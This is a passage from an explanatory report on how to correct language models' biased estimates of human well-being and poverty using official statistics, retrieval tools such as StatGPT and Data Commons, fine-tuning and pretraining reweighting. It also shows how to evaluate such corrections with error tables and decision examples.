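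A model's choice between programmes depends less on how pessimistic it is overall than on whether it is equally pessimistic about every problem. Suppose a clinic and a flood barrier cost the same and help each affected person equally. Illness affects 10% of a district and flooding 5%, so the clinic is the better choice. If writers cover people affected by either problem three times as often as people who are not, the text suggests rates of 25% for illness and 13.6% for flooding, and the clinic still comes first. If they overreport only flooding, it appears more common than illness (13.6% against 10%), and a model that relied on the text would recommend the barrier.

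Coverage is this uneven in practice, and often much more so. For each crash, web text mentions planes thousands of times more often than cars. A model could steer money towards dramatic disasters and away from common illnesses even if its estimates were right on average. The calculation also depends on how much a clinic or a barrier helps each affected person, and that has to be estimated from studies of similar projects. A model with a perfectly accurate picture of the district could still recommend the wrong project if it overestimated how well flood barriers work.

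## Correcting a model's welfare beliefs with statistics

Statistical grounding means tying a model's answers to survey or official data. Users and developers can do this at four points. The table lists them from the easiest to change, the prompt, to the hardest, the pretraining text.

| Where to act | What someone does | What it can fix | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Adds a figure or finding to the question | Answers about the subject of that figure | The model misreads the figure or applies it too widely |
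| Retrieval or tools | Lets the model query an official database | Missing and outdated figures | The query fetches the wrong statistic, or no statistic exists |
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on statistics or survey answers | Gaps in common facts, and habits such as not looking things up | The figures go out of date, or the training changes unrelated answers |
| Pretraining text | Gives survey reports more weight and crisis reports less | Perhaps the model's general picture of how people live | Nobody knows the right weights |

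Giving a model accurate statistics can raise or lower its estimates of well-being, depending on whether those estimates were too low or too high. In one experiment, the statistics lowered a model's estimates of life satisfaction.

### One sentence in the prompt

In the 64-country study, Claude 3.5 Haiku overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct this by adding to the prompt the general finding that average life satisfaction is usually lower in Sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. They chose Claude because it was the most cautious model in the experiment with unicorn voices and dinosaurs, so a correction seemed less likely to spread to other subjects.

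With the sentence in its prompt, Claude estimated the satisfaction of 14,000 people, 1,000 from each of 14 countries. These were the four African countries; Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, where models tend to guess too low; and Canada, Germany, Japan, Myanmar and the United States.

The sentence lowered Claude's estimates for all four African countries to significantly below those for comparable Americans. Errors in the region became much smaller, but a gap remained between the estimates and people's real answers. Accurate information reduced the errors by making the estimates more pessimistic, so an instruction to be more optimistic would have increased the errors.

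Predictions also changed for countries that the sentence did not mention. The preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee et al., 2025) suggests that the sentence altered how much weight Claude gave to characteristics such as income and health. For example, a model told that people in a poor region are less satisfied might start to treat poverty as more harmful everywhere. It would then lower its estimate for a poor Colombian, whose satisfaction it may already have underestimated.

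The sentence gave a direction but no amount, so a partial correction is unsurprising. The results for individual countries are also relative to the United States, so if Claude's guesses for Americans changed too, the shift for Africans could look larger or smaller than it was. The team compared prompts that included the sentence with prompts that left it out. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show whether some of the changes elsewhere came from the longer prompt.

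Supplying the exact figures might seem safer, but a model can fail to use them. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested chatbots on official statistics. They asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports these results:

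| How the team asked | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages probably count individual growth rates, since 34% of ten tables isn't a whole number. Five attempts are too few to conclude that loading the publication made the answers worse, but it didn't solve the problem. A long report contains thousands of numbers, and the model has to find the right country, year and edition. Someone who wants advice about a district in Tajikistan would probably do better to paste in the one relevant figure, with its year and definition, than to attach a whole survey report.

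### Looking up the official figure

Tebrake and colleagues propose that models look up the numbers instead of generating them. In their system, StatGPT, a model turns the user's question into a structured query, and an official agency's database returns the published figure. They say this retrieves the exact figure every time. It should prevent errors of memory and copying, but the user will still get a misleading answer if the query is for the wrong statistic.

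In an example from an IMF presentation (2025), a chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1, whereas the IMF had published 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The wrong number looked close enough that few readers would have noticed. A database would have returned one of the published figures, but the user would still have needed to know whether it was gross or net. Similarly, a question about how many people in Tajikistan are poor could be answered with the number living below $3.00 a day, below $8.30 a day, or below the country's own poverty line.

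Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2026), in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can find the right statistic. They gave eight models 22 tools for searching World Bank data and doing arithmetic. To find out which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017, for instance, a model had to

1. search for the right indicator and get its code,
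2. get the codes of the countries in Western Europe,
3. retrieve each country's figure for 2017, and
4. use a tool to pick the highest.

On 400 questions of this kind, accuracy ranged from 28% for Llama 3.3 70B in its worst set-up to 86% for Qwen 3 32B in its best. Ferguson and colleagues never saw a model invent a data value, because the models always tried to retrieve one. But Llama invented indicator codes, which led to failed lookups and wrong answers. Accuracy fell without the arithmetic tools, by about ten percentage points even for the best model. These models are fairly small by current standards, so the results may understate what the newest ones can do.

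Doing calculations in code seems to matter for more complex data too. Dotter and Shao (2026) found in *Trusting your LLM* that models were much more accurate when they ran code on a dataset and made large errors when they only reasoned about it. A summary by the publisher, Mathematica, puts the models' accuracy on descriptive tasks at 75% to 92%, with wider differences on questions of cause and effect. Whether a charity's cash programme made people happier is a question of cause and effect.

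A chatbot can also report a figure without its context. The OECD (2026) warns that chatbots may leave out the year a figure refers to, a note about a revision, or the name of the agency that produced it. It also warns that old series may keep circulating after an agency has replaced them. As evidence, it cites Thelwall and colleagues (2025), who had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. Similarly, a model that finds a poverty figure from before June 2025 might not mention that the World Bank has since changed its poverty line.

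### Google's Data Commons

Data Commons is Google's free collection of public statistics from sources such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. In 2024 it held more than 250 billion data points. That year Google released DataGemma, a set of open models trained to consult the collection. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods for doing this.

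In retrieval interleaved generation (RIG), the model writes a short question beside each statistic in its answer. If it writes that life expectancy in Niger is 60, it also writes something like "What is the life expectancy in Niger?" A separate program identifies the place and the statistic from the question and fetches the figure from Data Commons. The user then sees both the model's number and the official one. The team taught the models to do this with only about 400 examples.

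In retrieval augmented generation (RAG), a small model first breaks the user's request into simple questions, and Data Commons returns tables. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes the answer with the tables in its prompt. The tables can be very long, so the prompts averaged 38,000 tokens.

The team tried both methods on 101 requests, nearly all of them about public statistics.

| What the team checked | Without Data Commons | With Data Commons |
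|---|---|---|
| Figures in RIG answers, smaller model | 4.9% correct | 57.7% correct |
| Figures in RIG answers, larger model | 16.7% correct | 58.8% correct |
| Figures in RAG answers | 39% correct | about 99% correct |

The two methods' scores are not comparable. For RIG, the team checked whether the figure from Data Commons correctly answered the request. It often did not, mostly because the system returned a related statistic instead of the right one. For RAG, the team checked the answer against the table the system retrieved. The 99% therefore shows that Gemini copied numbers accurately, but it is weaker evidence that they came from the right table. The 39% is based on only 28 figures.

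Gemini's conclusions were less reliable than its figures. Between 72% and 76% of the conclusions were correct, and the rest were wrong or unsupported by the data. In one example, the model inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. RIG also leaves the wording around the figures to the model. One answer said that the world's use of renewable energy "has been increasing significantly" next to official figures of 16.87% for 2000 and 18.71% for 2021, a rise that could as easily be called slow.

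The larger problem was the limited coverage of Data Commons. Only 24% to 29% of the RAG answers used any of its statistics, and a common reason was that it had no relevant data. It had far more statistics on the United States than on other rich countries, and fewer still on the rest of the world. The system would probably have been least useful for places like Niger, where a model's beliefs most need correcting.

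In September 2025, Google (2025) made the collection available to other models by launching a Data Commons server for AI agents, which are models that can carry out several steps and use tools. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside data. The agent writes the queries itself, so it doesn't need DataGemma's special training. Users can download the statistics as a table, according to Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*. This makes the agent's answer easier to check. Users can also ask what data exists before they ask for a number, as in Data Commons' sample question about what data it has on water quality in Zimbabwe.

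Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, announced a free version of the server that runs on Google's computers, but gave no accuracy figure. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026), in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, report that similar MCP servers improved retrieval accuracy by 95% in a US government pilot using federal data. If that is a relative gain, accuracy could have risen from 40% to 78%, for example, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of answers were right.

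Retrieval corrects the numbers in an answer, but the choice of questions can reintroduce reporting bias. Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* presents the ONE Data Agent, from the global campaigning organisation ONE, as a real-world use of the server. ONE was among the server's first users, and Google describes its agent as a tool for advocates. Campaigners have good reasons to look for what is going wrong. If a campaigner asks only for the five indicators on which Zimbabwe does worst, the server can return accurate figures and the report will still be one-sided.

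### Changing what the model learns

Fine-tuning could put the statistics into the model itself. A developer would take official tables, turn each figure into questions and answers in several wordings, and train the model on them. This could help in products without a database connection. It could also teach a model relationships, for instance that a step up the income scale raises satisfaction more in poorer countries. All four models in the life satisfaction study missed this relationship.

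The training has to contain the right facts. Afolabi and colleagues tested two small models that other developers had fine-tuned on African languages. One of them, N-ATLaS, was trained on roughly 200,000 examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but it correctly answered only 6% to 15% of the questions on Nigerian statistics, such as the fertility rate, depending on the language. That training wasn't designed to teach statistics, so the result doesn't show that training on statistics would fail.

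Figures learned this way would also go out of date. The World Bank raised its estimate of extreme poverty in 2024 twice within a year, and a model that had memorised the first figure would keep giving it until someone retrained it. Fine-tuning may therefore work better for teaching a habit, as RIG does, than for storing figures. It could also have side effects, since fine-tuning on documents about one group of people has changed how a model rates the world as a whole. Training on thousands of sentences about falling child mortality might make a model more optimistic about things that are getting worse.

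Developers could instead change the pretraining text. They would sort documents by place and subject, estimate which kinds of lives each group over-represents, and show the model documents about under-represented lives more often. In the hypothetical village whose newspaper prints three articles about each bad life and one about each good life, counting each article about a bad life as one third of an article would restore the true balance. But to choose that weight, the developer must know how much the newspaper over-reports bad lives, and an overestimate would make the village look too happy. Giving less weight to reports of hunger could also leave the model less able to help people who are hungry.

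Adding text is safer than removing it. Models seem to learn poorly from tables in PDF reports, so survey results could be added to the training set as ordinary sentences instead. Afolabi and colleagues expect retrieval to work better than more pretraining, although they also call for more African data in training sets. They have not yet tested whether adding the tables would help. A small amount of text might be enough, since about 1% extra text changed a model's choices a great deal in the experiment on descriptions of AI systems. However, that text repeated each scenario in thousands of versions.

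### Combining a guess with a survey

Suppose a model guesses that a country's average life satisfaction is 5.0, and guesses like this one typically miss by about 0.8 (their standard deviation). A survey of about 500 people gives an average of 6.2 with a standard error of 0.1, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another. If the two errors are independent and neither source leans in one direction, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

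combined estimate = (5.0 / 0.8² + 6.2 / 0.1²) / (1 / 0.8² + 1 / 0.1²) = (7.81 + 620) / (1.56 + 100) ≈ 6.18

The survey gets more than 98% of the weight, so the model's guess changes the answer by only 0.02. If the survey had only about 30 respondents, its standard error would be around 0.4, the guess would get 20% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 5.96.

Where no survey exists, the estimate remains 5.0 with an uncertainty of 0.8. The true average could easily lie between about 3.4 and 6.6, a range that includes both Botswana (3.46) and Kyrgyzstan (6.05) on the Cantril ladder. The 0.8 is also doubtful, because researchers can measure the error in these guesses only for countries that have surveys. Countries without surveys tend to be poorer and have less text online, so the guesses for them could be worse.

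Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. The error of an average has two parts:

error of the average = bias that all the models share + average of their separate errors

If ten models each guess one point too low and also make small random errors, averaging their guesses removes most of the random error, but the average is still about one point too low. Some shared bias is likely because models learn from overlapping text. A model may also have learned its guess from an earlier round of the same survey. The formula then counts that survey twice, and the result looks more certain than it is.

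Researchers could estimate a model's bias in countries with survey data and subtract it from the model's estimates for other countries, but this would work only if the bias were the same in both groups. A correction based on Latin America, where models underestimate well-being, would raise their estimates for Ethiopia, which are already too high.

Another idea is to have a model simulate survey respondents where there are no real ones. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), whom the OECD cites, compared simulated answers with real ones under conditions that should have favoured the simulation. About 48% of the statistical relationships in the simulated data differed significantly from the real ones, and a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. The OECD adds that simulated respondents make groups look more uniform than they are and misrepresent minorities. They may be useful for trying out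 a questionnaire, but not as a substitute for a survey.

### What official figures leave out

Statistics are often missing where lives are worst. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that surveys are expensive and hard to carry out in poor countries, and that some governments don't want them. Ferguson and colleagues used only questions with complete data in their main test, so the accuracy they report doesn't show how accurate models are when data are missing.

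Gaps in official statistics can make a region look better off than it is. For example, suppose a region has five countries with equal populations. Four report poverty rates of 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%. The fifth is at war and publishes no figure, but its actual rate is 75%. A tool that averages the available figures gives 25%, while the true average is 35%, even though every figure it used is official and correct. The tool should at least show the user which country is missing.

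Old figures cause similar trouble. Afghanistan's average life evaluation has fallen by almost 2.7 points since the 2013 report, so a model that relied on the 2013 figure would greatly overestimate it. In such cases the news may be better evidence than the statistics, and a grounded model should not ignore it. The precision formula can account for a survey's age by giving it a larger uncertainty. If war has broken out since the survey that found 6.2, its uncertainty might be 1.0 instead of 0.1. The combined estimate then falls to 5.47, with 61% of the weight on the model's guess, which may draw on recent reports. How much to raise the uncertainty is a matter of judgement, but 0.1 would clearly be too low.

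An average also doesn't show how many people are badly off. Everyone in one village might rate their life at 6, while half the people in a second village say 9 and the other half say 3. Both villages average 6, but only the second has people who urgently need help. Supplying the average could even make a model worse at identifying them, since models already overestimate the life satisfaction of the least satisfied people. A better prompt would include the share of people who answered 4 or lower, which anyone with the survey data can calculate.

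Even when a model looks up a poverty figure, that figure depends on a judgement about where to set the poverty line. If a tool returns only "the poverty rate", that line has already been chosen for the user. The tool could instead name the line and give a figure for a second one, for example by reporting that 811 million people live below $3.00 a day and 3.7 billion live below $8.30.

A developer who believes that models are too gloomy could make them too optimistic instead. Telling a model that life is usually better than the news suggests might improve its answers about Mexico, but it would make its estimates for Ethiopia less accurate and could lead it to play down the worldwide rise in worry. A government that relied on such a model might cut support for people who still need it. Telling the model to look up the figure and report it, whether it is good or bad, avoids this bias.

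### How to test a correction

Checking only whether a model's answers have become more optimistic doesn't distinguish a good correction from a slanted one, and neither does the average signed error alone. In the invented example below, a minus sign means the model rated life satisfaction too low.

| Country | Original error | After adding 0.5 to every answer | After supplying survey results |
|---|---|---|---|
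| A | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| D | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Average signed error | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average size of error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

Adding half a point to every answer removes the overall pessimism without making the answers more accurate. The directional index, which counts pessimistic and optimistic errors, would also be zero in both corrected columns. Researchers therefore need to report both the size and the direction of the errors, separately for rich and poor countries.

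The questions should cover both levels and trends, with about as many worsening indicators as improving ones. For example, child deaths have fallen since 1990, poverty in Nigeria has risen since 2023, and the decline in extreme poverty worldwide has stalled since 2019. A model that always answers "better" would get only the first right. The researchers should also choose one source for each indicator in advance, as Afolabi and colleagues did for their 54 countries, because official sources sometimes disagree.

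Some figures should be ones that agencies published after the model's training ended, so it cannot have memorised them. A good model should use its lookup tools to find the new figure. If the tools are off, it should give the older figure with its year or respond that it doesn't have the answer. A few questions should have no answer in any database, to test whether the model reports the gap or guesses.

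The injection experiment suggests two more checks: including countries that the correction doesn't mention, to catch unintended changes, and testing a version of the prompt with an irrelevant sentence in it. Researchers should also choose the countries before looking at the model's errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues picked a region where they knew that Claude's estimates were too high. That is a reasonable way to test whether an error can be corrected, but a poor guide to how much the same correction would help in a country where the direction of the error is unknown.

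The last part of the test concerns advice, and it should use decisions that depend on the figure. In the earlier example of aid kits, giving one to every household is cheaper than visiting first only when more than 70% of households need one. Researchers could describe one district where the share is 50% and another where it is 85%, and ask for a plan with and without those figures:

| Share in need | Cost per household of visiting first | Cost per household of kits for all | Better plan |
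|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 10 | Visit first |
| 85% | 11.5 | 10 | Kits for all |

A model that uses the figures should recommend a different plan for each district. A pessimistic model might recommend kits for all in both, and one that had only become more optimistic might recommend visits in both. Researchers should score how much money each plan wastes as well as whether the model quotes the share correctly. Gemini's mistakes with the Data Commons tables show that a model can copy a number accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.
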